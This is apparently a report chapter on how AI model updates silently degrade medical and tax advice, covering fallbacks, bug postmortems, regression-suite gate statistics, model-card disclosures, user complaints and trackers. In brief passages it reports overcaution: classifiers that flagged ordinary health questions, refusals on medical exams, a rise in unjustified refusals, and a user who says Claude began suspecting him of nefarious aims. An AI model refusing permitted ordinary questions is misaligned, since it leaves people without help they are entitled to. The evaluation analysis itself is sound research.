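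Many of the flagged requests were ordinary health questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced narrower classifiers that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. It listed interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among the uses that would benefit. By then, requests that were still flagged went to the newer Opus 5.

The API handled flagged requests differently from the app. It returned a refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. This probably explains the empty replies that Okonkwo and colleagues received when they gave Fable 5 medical exams.

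Their results also show how much the fallback matters. On MedQA, Fable 5 answered 79.7% of all questions correctly and refused 17.4%. If Opus 4.8 had taken over the refused questions and matched its usual 95%, the combined score would have been

79.7 + 0.174 × 95 ≈ 96.2%.

That is slightly better than Opus 4.8 alone. An app built on Fable 5 would have been at least as good as before at these questions with the fallback, but 15 points worse without it, even though the weights were the same.

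When a question falls back to the previous best model, the person asking gets roughly the advice they would have got before the update, so for them it isn't a regression. But quality becomes uneven, because one question may go to the new model and the next to the old one. It can also be hard to see what triggered the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks for Opus 5 cover files, memory and search results as well as the user's message. Two people could therefore type the same question and get answers from different models.

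The fallback also made independent test results hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and it published a blended score. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with the fallback and once with refusals counted as failures. On graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93.2% with the fallback to 55.6% without it, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its overall score on Vals AI's main index barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%. Auditors therefore need to record which model gave each answer.

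### Server faults in August 2025

Faults in the software that runs a model can make its answers worse without anyone deciding to change anything. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such bugs, which overlapped in August and September 2025 and did not change the model's weights.

One bug sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic then raised the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others got none.

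Another bug gave high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The third bug affected how the next word is picked. A model gives each possible word a probability, and the software chooses among the most likely ones. A bug in the code for Google's chips sometimes left out the most likely word. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this bug with an earlier workaround, and exposed it by removing the workaround.

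Users noticed the drop in quality first, and Anthropic credited their detailed reports with helping it identify and isolate the bugs. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic published how many requests the misrouting affected, but not how much worse the answers were.

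Outsiders struggle to detect such faults. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected a silent change to the servers. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so random variation could also explain the result.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three causes, and again none was a change to the model's weights. Anthropic described the causes in a post-mortem that April.

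On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes spent so long reasoning that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much faster replies. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and the company restored high effort on April 7. It identified the problem through user feedback and did not publish a measurement of how much worse the results had become.

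On March 26, a change meant to make old sessions resume faster introduced a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued the task without access to why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

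On April 16, Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt, partly to make the new Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The model was instructed to "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail" and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

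### What carries over from code to advice

Almost all the effects measured in these two post-mortems were in programming, so the size of the losses can't be applied to health or tax advice. The causes could still affect such advice, some more easily than others.

Reducing reasoning time probably hurts difficult advice as well. On HealthBench Professional, what appears to be the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 scored about ten points higher than GPT-5.2 Instant. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The caching bug matters less for a single question, because it affected only long sessions that users left and later resumed. It could have harmed someone working through a complicated tax return over several days.

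Mistakes in advice may do more damage than mistakes in code. A programming assistant can run its program and try again if it fails, but a person with a medical question may act on the first reply.

The length limit probably carries over most directly, because the most important part of a reply is often something the person didn't ask about. Suppose someone mentions early in a conversation that they take lithium for bipolar disorder. Later they write that they have hurt their back, and ask how much ibuprofen they can take and what else might help. Ibuprofen can raise the amount of lithium in the blood to a toxic level. Without a limit, the model might write this invented reply of 165 words:

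| Part of the reply | Words |
|---|---|
| **Dose, spacing and daily maximum** | 40 |
| **Taking the tablets with food** | 15 |
| **Heat, gentle movement and how long recovery takes** | 40 |
| **Danger of combining ibuprofen with lithium, and advice to ask a pharmacist first** | 45 |
| **Signs of lithium poisoning** | 25 |

The first three parts answer the question in 95 words. The warning about lithium would bring the reply to 140 words, so a model that keeps to 100 and puts the direct answer first will leave it out. The remaining advice is accurate in general, but following it could poison this person.

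A good reply would start with the warning and leave out the advice about heat and movement. Anthropic's wording also allowed longer replies when the task required them. But that exception helps only if the model recognises that lithium changes the answer, which is less likely if the interaction is obscure or the person mentioned the drug many messages earlier.

Ordinary tests would probably miss the loss, because it would barely move an average score. To catch it, a tester would have to include conversations like this one and compare the replies with and without the length limit.

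## Regression suites and pre-release review

A regression suite is a set of test conversations that a company runs on every new version of a model before release. Engineers compare the results with the previous version's to decide whether the new version is ready. A suite for advice is harder to build than one for code, because specialists first have to agree on what a good answer contains.

### Building a suite for one field

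A company that wants to keep its model's advice about medicines from getting worse usually starts with past failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* adds that the team responsible for an incident should write a test for it, and that the test then stays in the suite.

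A regression suite built from past failures covers only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Pharmacists can fill some of the gaps by writing cases about dangers no user has reported, such as taking ibuprofen with lithium. Real user traffic adds the vague, misspelt questions that an expert would be unlikely to invent, though a random sample will contain few emergencies.

The suite also needs cases that call for less caution. If every test patient took lithium, a model that sent everyone to a pharmacist would pass. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times, so it included questions that Claude should answer without searching.

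An expert writes a rubric for each case. Anthropic's rule is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on an answer. They would probably agree on whether a reply "warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels", but not on whether it "shows appropriate caution". The expert also writes a sample answer that meets every criterion, to show that the case can be passed. If specialists disagree on the substance, as they do about some mental-health answers, the company has to choose a standard or leave the case out.

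A language model has to grade most advice, and experts have to check the grader. Overall agreement with the experts is a poor measure of the grader's quality. Suppose pharmacists find that 10 of 200 answers lack a vital warning, and the grader passes 4 of those 10 but agrees with the pharmacists on the rest. Its overall agreement is 98%, but it misses 40% of the dangerous answers.

The test may also be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after Anthropic fixed such faults and gave it a less restrictive setup. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly.

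The company then freezes part of the suite so that it can test successive versions on the same cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the frozen cases whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or much of the document collection changes. The company compares the results with those of the previous version, checking for new errors or weakened refusals and ignoring harmless differences in wording. However, frozen cases go out of date, and developers may gradually tune the model to them. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) therefore recommend testing each update on a fresh set of cases as well.

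### How well a three-point gate works

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version if its results are bad enough. Suppose the medicines suite has 200 cases, and the gate blocks any version that passes at least six fewer cases than its predecessor, a fall of three percentage points. How well the gate works depends on the discordance rate, the share of cases whose result changes between versions in either direction. Assume this rate is 15%, or about 30 cases.

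If the update made no real difference, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The difference between losses and gains then has a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.15) ≈ 5.5 cases.

A net loss of six or more cases will occur by chance about 16% of the time. If the update really lowers the pass rate by five points, the net loss averages ten cases, but chance will bring it below six about 20% of the time. The gate therefore blocks one harmless update in six and lets through one harmful update in five. Other discordance rates give these results:

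| Cases whose result changes | Harmless updates blocked | Real five-point losses missed |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 4% | 6% |
| **15%** | 16% | 20% |
| **25%** | 22% | 26% |

At 15% discordance, raising the threshold to five points would cut false alarms to 4% but miss almost half of the real five-point losses. Expanding the suite to 800 cases and keeping the original three-point threshold would lower both rates. The gate would then block about 2% of harmless updates and miss about 6% of five-point losses, but experts would have to write and maintain 600 more cases. With a separate 200-case gate for each of 40 fields, almost every harmless update would fail at least one gate, so labs should probably investigate a failure before blocking a release.

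For the most dangerous mistakes, a company may prefer to block a version after a single failure. Under that rule, a version that gives the right warning 99.9% of the time would be blocked about 45% of the time if it were tested three times on each of 200 cases.

A gate based on the net result also lets a gain in one kind of advice cancel a loss in another. Ten better answers about taking tablets with food could offset ten missing warnings about overdoses. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats improving an AI agent as a series of software releases, counts gains and losses separately. A company could do the same and give losses more weight.

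Engineers can test the gate by planting a fault. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed key safety rules from the prompt of a system that handled support tickets. The share of replies that followed policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of 60 tickets and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the change on both. It also rejected a subtler change that lowered the share by only two points on one set, or about one ticket in 60. A gate this strict would probably block many harmless updates too.

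A gate's own record is weaker evidence. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that approved 36 of 38 test runs. None of the approved builds later triggered a rollback, but the later runs used the same criteria, so they would have missed any faults the earlier runs missed.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's main safety test, Production Benchmarks, is a set of difficult conversations representative of real traffic. OpenAI chose them because earlier models handled them badly. A model's score is the share of its replies that stay within policy. OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the set in October 2025.

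In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI marks changes that are significant on a paired McNemar test and describes the model as "comparable" to its predecessor in the other categories. One of those is hateful content, where the score fell from 90.4% to 82.7%. Those scores would match 47 and 43 good replies out of 52, a net loss of four. If the set is that small, the drop could not have been significant, because even four losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.125. With so few conversations in a category, the label "comparable" is weak evidence that the model did not get worse.

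Two further sets use a grading model with web access to measure factual errors. One consists of conversations in which users of earlier models reported a mistake. In newer cards, OpenAI reports both whether a model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. The set is useful for checking that old mistakes stay fixed, but it is poorly suited to finding regressions, because a question that the previous version got wrong can't become a negative flip. It also leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice.

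The other set contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates on them by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. This is the closest OpenAI comes to publishing a general test of specialist advice, but it combines three fields in one figure. Suppose each field has the same number of prompts and started with an error rate of 10%. If the rate fell to 1% in medicine and finance but stayed at 10% in law, the combined rate would be 4%, a fall of 60% with no improvement in law. The error rate also covers only false statements, so it would not show whether a model had left out necessary warnings.

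OpenAI also replays recent conversations through a candidate model to forecast how often it will fail, then checks the forecasts against real traffic after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that it generally outperforms traditional evaluations. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic, the estimated rates of disallowed content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. The method could supply realistic test cases for health or tax advice, but a grader would have to recognise bad advice as well as disallowed content.

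Google publishes changes from an earlier model, marking improvements in green and regressions in red. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* shows a 0.84-point rise in unjustified refusals and a 0.47-point decline in the tone of refusals compared with Gemini 3 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says such results come from automated tests, without human evaluation. These measures would not detect an incorrect dose. Google has also long run a second kind of test, which it calls "assurance evaluations". It told Fortune (2025) that its then-latest Gemini model had undergone both these and "development evaluations" before release, though it had not yet published the model's card.

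Anthropic's guide distinguishes capability tests, on which models score low at first, from regression tests, which a model should pass nearly every time. Once a model does well on a capability test, the test can move into the regression suite. The guide describes methods in detail but doesn't include a regression suite for health, law or finance. After the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic promised to run a broad suite on each model for every change to the product's system prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable.

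### Results that inform and results that block

Many of the regressions in OpenAI's cards did not stop a release. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor on gory content (70.3%, down from 86.7%) and disallowed sexual content (80.6%, down from 85.7%), but OpenAI released it with an extra safeguard against graphic sexual content. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of harmful requests, OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and left the rest for future updates. It also released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 despite the significant decline on self-harm.

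OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it internally, as part of its controls on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and act without supervision. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. But its cards for May and August 2026 give no score at which poor health or crisis advice would block a launch. According to the July card, a forecast 40% rise in disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07%) did not breach the "safety bar", but the card doesn't specify where that bar is.

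Anthropic also releases models that are worse than their predecessors in some respect. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such decisions to judgement. Holding back GPT-5.6 Sol over its self-harm results, for example, would have kept users on a weaker medical adviser. But if a company sets no limit in advance, it can always find an improvement that seems to outweigh the loss. Publishing the limit would let outsiders see when the company made an exception.

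### Frameworks for teams that build on these models

A hospital or tax firm that builds on someone else's model can set its own requirements for accepting an update. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li's *Test Before You Deploy* (April 2026) proposes that such teams write a "production contract" of measurable requirements, group their tests by risk, and review any update that breaks a requirement in any group. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on complex code, follow the required format every time, and produce no security violations. A clinic might require adequate answers to 95% of routine questions and no missed emergencies.

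Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface. The models' output varied more on tasks that required a strict data format than on database and login functions. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A single overall score could have hidden this difference between types of task.

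The trial was small and manual, and it did not test advice. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell whether a suite covers enough. Even a perfect result over 125 independent attempts (25 prompts, five runs each) would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.4%, so meeting a contract that demands zero failures doesn't guarantee that the model will never fail.

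*RADE* (November 2026) is a proposal without experiments. It separates harms that can reasonably be priced, such as a mistaken refund, from those that can only be ranked by severity, such as a serious clinical error. It sets a maximum probability for each severe harm. This limit applies to every affected group, and savings elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it. By this standard, an update that gave better advice on average but missed too many emergencies would fail.

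For updates, Abbas and colleagues propose a simple drift statistic:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. Suppose a clinic runs 200 questions through both versions. The new version answers six questions that the old one passed to a nurse, and passes on six that the old one answered. Both versions pass on the same number, so the overall rate is unchanged, but D is 12/200, or 6%. The statistic gives the clinic 12 cases to inspect.

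A change in outcome type may be an improvement, so D can't show whether the new version is better. It also doesn't measure changes within a type. If both versions answer a question about ibuprofen and only the new one gets the dose wrong, D stays at zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately. Finer outcome types would also help. For example, if asking for context and referring someone both counted as "answer", D would not reflect a decline in triage like GPT-5.3 Instant's. A clinic should first measure D between two runs of the old version to allow for chance variation.

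### Why suites miss narrow losses

Even a well-built suite may fail to catch a loss in a small part of a field. The argument has four premises:

1. A suite can detect losses only on the kinds of case it contains.
2. Specialist fields have too many distinct cases for anyone to list.
3. Companies tend to replace tests that every model passes with harder ones.
4. Decision-makers mostly see averages, which hide small groups of cases.

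If all four hold, an update can do serious damage in a narrow area and still pass every test.

Programming provides good evidence for the first premise. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), language models repaired programs after a software library or other component had changed. Tests that used typical inputs approved 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. Programmers can find such an input because release notes describe what changed, but nobody has an equivalent list of what a new model version has lost.

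No suite can include every pair of medicines, since a thousand medicines form 499,500 possible pairs, but a suite can still catch broad regressions. If an update makes a model drop interaction warnings in general, the model will fail on many pairs, and a modest sample would reveal the problem. A random sample of 200 cases would have an 87% chance of including at least one broken case if 1% of the cases in a field broke, but only an 18% chance if 0.1% broke. Reviewers can also easily dismiss a single new failure as noise when 30 results have changed.

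Anthropic points out that a test on which a model scores perfectly can still detect a regression, although it can no longer show improvement. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because its older tests had become too easy. For the harmful-request test on which GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell, it removed examples that all its models handled safely. This makes differences between current models easier to see, but a later model could start failing on the removed examples without anyone noticing.

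The triage loss in GPT-5.3 Instant supports the last premise, but OpenAI found the loss by breaking down the score, so the problem is avoidable. The argument is strongest for isolated losses, such as a forgotten interaction between two rare drugs. Suites can catch broader losses if they contain enough cases from each field and someone checks each field's results separately.

### Remedies and their costs

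Language models can write additional test cases for each field cheaply. In *Accepted but Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote test inputs without seeing the program or the hidden tests. With three of these inputs per task, all from one model call, the gate approved only 7.0% of wrong repairs. In an earlier study, however, model-written inputs led the gate to reject too many correct repairs. For medicines, a model could turn each warning on a drug's label into several patient conversations. The main expense is the time of a pharmacist, who has to check that the expected answers are right.

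Companies can save expert time by asking for review only where the two versions' results differ. If results differ on 15% of 200 cases, experts compare 30 pairs of answers, which takes five hours instead of 33 at ten minutes each. *LLM Readiness Harness* proposes a similar audit of cases on which models disagree or barely pass. But an automatic grader has to find the changed results, so experts won't see any losses it misses. Having them also review a random sample of apparently unchanged cases would help estimate how many losses the grader misses.

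Reporting results for each slice separately takes almost no extra computing. Most of the effort goes into collecting enough cases for each slice and investigating the extra false alarms. Published slice results also give critics more bad results to quote, which may be why companies publish few of them.

A company can also keep the old version for risky cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* suggests using the old model or a human reviewer when the new model's answer is likely to be worse, though the paper's warning signals missed most flips when used for this. If a regression suite has already found a weak subject, sending conversations about that subject to the old model may work better. For example, OpenAI could have kept sending conversations about self-harm to the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant until GPT-5.6 Sol matched it. This requires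 running two models and recognising the relevant conversations early enough, and users in those conversations wouldn't get the new model's improvements.

Compatibility training is meant to prevent these losses by training the new model to preserve what the old one did well. Yan and colleagues tried this in image recognition, and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) applied it to language models. The method requires extra training and a set of questions that the old model answered correctly. In an advisory field, experts have to identify the correct answers, or the new model may learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. The protection also may not extend to cases outside the training set, which are the ones a regression suite is most likely to miss.

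## User complaints and monitoring after release

After a version is released, people ask it far more questions than any regression suite contains, including many that nobody thought to test. These questions have no answer key, so companies have to infer whether the advice got worse from other signs, most of which are weak in specialist fields.

### Five channels

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it misses |
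|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs up or down** | Whether the user liked an answer | Errors the user didn't notice |
| **Support tickets and in-app reports** | Specific failures, often with the conversation attached | Failures that nobody bothers to report |
| **Public complaints** | Sudden changes that many people dislike | How common the problem is, and its cause |
| **Usage statistics** | People leaving, or using the product less | Wrong advice that satisfied the person |
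| **Automated classifiers** | Known kinds of bad reply, across large numbers of conversations | Kinds of bad reply that nobody has defined |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is useful partly because it comes with a conversation. On claude.ai, clicking either one shares the conversation with Anthropic, whose engineers otherwise have limited access to what users write. A single rated conversation may therefore be more useful as an example to read than as a vote. After users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic said that people who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find the faults.

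Usage statistics can help locate a fault. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team trained models to relate hourly user retention to the hardware, software version, time of day and other details of each request. The results gave some support to a separate finding that older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using that hardware. Retention is less informative about advice, because someone with a tax question may not return for a year even if the answer was good, and someone who got a pleasing but wrong answer may return sooner.

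The alarms that companies use for ordinary software don't help either, because they detect crashes, failed requests and delays, not fluent wrong answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies unnoticed failures in AI systems, estimates that developers take between a day and several weeks to detect a silent change in a model's behaviour.

### What users notice

Users quickly notice a change in tone, a needless refusal or broken formatting, because they don't need to know the subject to see it. In July 2026, Grush complained in *I used to love Claude* that over a few weeks Claude had begun to misread his intentions and suspect him of asking about something nefarious. He is a technology journalist, but he didn't need that expertise to notice the change.

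Users can bring even a rare fault to a lab's attention if it is easy to notice. Some Codex users reported that replies switched language in the middle of a sentence, in one case from English to Korean. OpenAI traced this to a bug that it believes affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If the same share of conversations about medicines had contained a wrong dose in fluent English, very few people would probably have reported it.

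People report wrong advice only if they discover that it was wrong, remember where it came from and think it worth telling the company. Most people also see only one version's answer, so they can't tell whether an earlier version would have answered better. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking personal guidance from Claude mentioned also consulting family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Some of the others may have done so without mentioning it, but many probably had nothing to compare Claude's answer with. Transcripts rarely show what people did next, so Anthropic has proposed follow-up interviews.

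Professionals who use a model every day are an exception, because they can judge its answers and remember how it used to perform. Some also keep records. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, to document how the assistant's behaviour had changed. An accountant who asks a model about similar returns every week could do something comparable on a smaller scale, but a taxpayer who asks once a year could not.

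Businesses with their own test cases are another exception. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it sometimes ignores that instruction. No error appears, customer satisfaction slips, and the company needs weeks to work out why. The guide recommends rerunning a fixed set of prompts continuously, not only when the company releases something itself. A clinic could do this with fifty patient questions. It would learn how well the model in its own software answers them, but not necessarily how well the app its patients use at home does.

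### How much traffic a rare subject needs

Suppose a company tests an update by giving the old and new versions one million messages each, and 0.1% of those messages are about tax. Each version then gets 1,000 tax messages. If users rate 1% of the answers, the company has ten tax ratings per version.

Suppose the update doubles the share of seriously wrong tax answers from 2% to 4%. Ten rated answers from the old version would contain an average of 0.2 seriously wrong ones, and ten from the new version would contain 0.4. There is a 54% chance that neither set contains any, and in that case the ratings can't reveal the decline even if every user is a tax expert.

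The number of graded answers needed from each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140. A standard correction for small counts raises it to about 1,240, so the company needs roughly 1,200 graded conversations per version.

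To collect 1,200 tax ratings, each version would have to handle 120 million messages. This assumes that users recognise every wrong answer. If they give a thumbs-down to only one in ten wrong answers, the rates to compare are 0.2% and 0.4%. Detecting that difference takes about 11,700 ratings per version, which requires more than a billion messages. Thumbs-down for other reasons, such as a correct but unwelcome tax bill, would raise these numbers further.

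An automated classifier does better because it can grade all 1,000 tax answers. If it made no mistakes, it would find about 20 wrong answers from the old version and 40 from the new, and the company would have roughly a 75% chance of getting a significant result. If it instead caught 80% of wrong answers and also flagged 5% of good ones, it would flag about 65 answers from the old version, 49 of them good, and about 80 from the new. The company would then need about 4,700 answers per version to detect that difference reliably. Several of the 1,000 messages may also come from the same conversation and share the same mistake, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent messages would.

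### What the companies say about their live measurements

Some important subjects make up much less than 0.1% of traffic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.01% suggested psychosis or mania. A million messages would include only about 100 that suggested psychosis or mania. If an update raised the share of bad replies to those messages from 0.2% to 0.4%, a company would need about 117 million messages of overall traffic per version to detect the change, even with a perfect classifier.

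OpenAI compares the difficulty to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its live results have "wide error bars" and treats them as an early signal. It keeps measuring after launch, partly to decide whether to route some conversations to a safer model.

A full launch solves the shortage of data, since ChatGPT handles far more than 117 million messages. But once everyone has the new version, the company can compare it only with earlier conversations, when people may have been asking different questions. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they studied user feedback on Claude. The share of rated conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released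 Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They didn't attribute the rise to the new models, because different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have grown to trust AI more. A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several weeks after launch.

Anthropic acknowledges that its sycophancy classifier may have misclassified some conversations. Staff checked a small subset by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Those users may differ from people who never click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

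### Complaints when nothing has changed

People also report a decline when the company says it has changed nothing. In August 2024, a Reddit post claiming that Claude had become much less capable drew wide agreement. Anthropic's Alex Albert replied that an investigation had found no widespread problem and that the company had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the software that ran it. Anthropic had rejected similar complaints that April, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, and some users later said performance had returned to normal.

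The article suggests several reasons why people might perceive a decline that hasn't happened. They come to expect more as they get used to a model, and they sometimes get a bad answer by chance. Chance alone could produce thousands of sincere complaints. If a million people each asked an unchanging model 20 questions in a week, and it answered 10% of questions badly, each person would get two bad answers on average, but about 11,000 people would get six or more. To them the model would seem to have become three times worse, and when they looked online they would find others who agreed.

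Sometimes users do get worse results because they have started using the product differently. In the Codex investigation, OpenAI found that a growing share of sessions were so long that the software had to replace the earlier conversation with a summary. Its tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary. Users had also connected more external tools over time, and OpenAI advises keeping such setups simple. The same could happen with medical advice if people started having longer conversations about an illness and the assistant lost track of a medicine they had mentioned early on.

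OpenAI investigated the Codex complaints even though neither its own use of the product nor its main metrics showed a problem. It moved its staff to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 internal feature switches, and began sorting through over 100 reports a day. It found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline.

At least one fault outlasted that investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch writes that a change to how the program started up reached users on October 1, 2025. johnzfitch reported the fault on January 8, 2026, with its cause, measurements and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. The fault therefore lasted about 100 days, even though the product's users can test its output immediately.

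Company denials have also often covered less than the complaints did. DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* (2023) describes the first wave of complaints about ChatGPT. During that wave, OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick said models in the API didn't change without notice. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *The API does not just change without us telling you* that this statement didn't cover ChatGPT itself, which most people were using.

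Claude Code users made similar complaints in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on April 16 that Anthropic acknowledged lowering the default reasoning effort but denied doing so to save computing power. The article also suggested habituation, the tendency to notice more flaws as the novelty wears off, as a possible explanation. A week later Anthropic confirmed two further causes, one of which it had fixed six days before the article appeared. The complaints had looked vague and inconsistent because the faults affected different users at different times.

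A wave of complaints is a good reason to investigate but poor evidence of what went wrong. A company's statement that the model's weights haven't changed doesn't rule out other changes to the product. Complaints are stronger evidence when they start on a particular date, come from people using the same feature, or include an example that others can reproduce. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence that specialist advice hasn't got worse.

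### Public trackers

Some outsiders rerun a fixed test every day instead of relying on impressions. One tracker, inspired by Anthropic's account of the 2025 faults, runs the latest release of Claude Code on selected tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of real programming problems. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes the tracker's operators as saying they aren't affiliated with the companies that make the models. Because the tracker always uses the latest release, it can't show whether a drop came from the model or the software around it.

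Brown reports results from a similar tracker in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. Claude Code's pass rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to about 52% in the last week. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% across three model versions.

The rise lasted a month, so it is probably real. The fall is less certain. Brown calls it statistically significant, but among 95 daily results, about five would pass the usual threshold by chance. If a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the true pass rate is 65%, the daily margin of error is about 13 points, as large as the fall. A full week of low results would be much stronger evidence. Brown also sells access to competing models and recommends not depending on one supplier, so confirmation from someone else would be useful.

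Ratings based on votes are less suitable for detecting decline. On the website Arena, people pick the better of two models' answers, and a model's rating depends on how often it wins. In a discussion of *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a project that charts these ratings over time, one critic objected that the ratings can't show whether a model has declined in absolute terms. An unchanged model wins less often when stronger rivals arrive.

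These trackers test programming because a computer can check whether a program works. A daily tracker for health advice would need a reliable grader, and 50 questions a day would be far too few to detect a rise in dangerous answers from 2% to 4%.

A cheaper approach is to look only for signs that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely next words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers averaged them over several requests and used a permutation test to check whether the averages had shifted. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra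 questions.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes across six of the providers. The method doesn't show whether a change made answers better or worse, or whether it came from the model or the hardware. But a hospital could use it to decide when to pay clinicians to regrade a set of test questions, instead of having them do it every week. It works only if a service reveals its probabilities, which patients using a chatbot app don't see. Of the services the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter, 23% revealed them.

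## Outside audits, and the record in law, tax and finance

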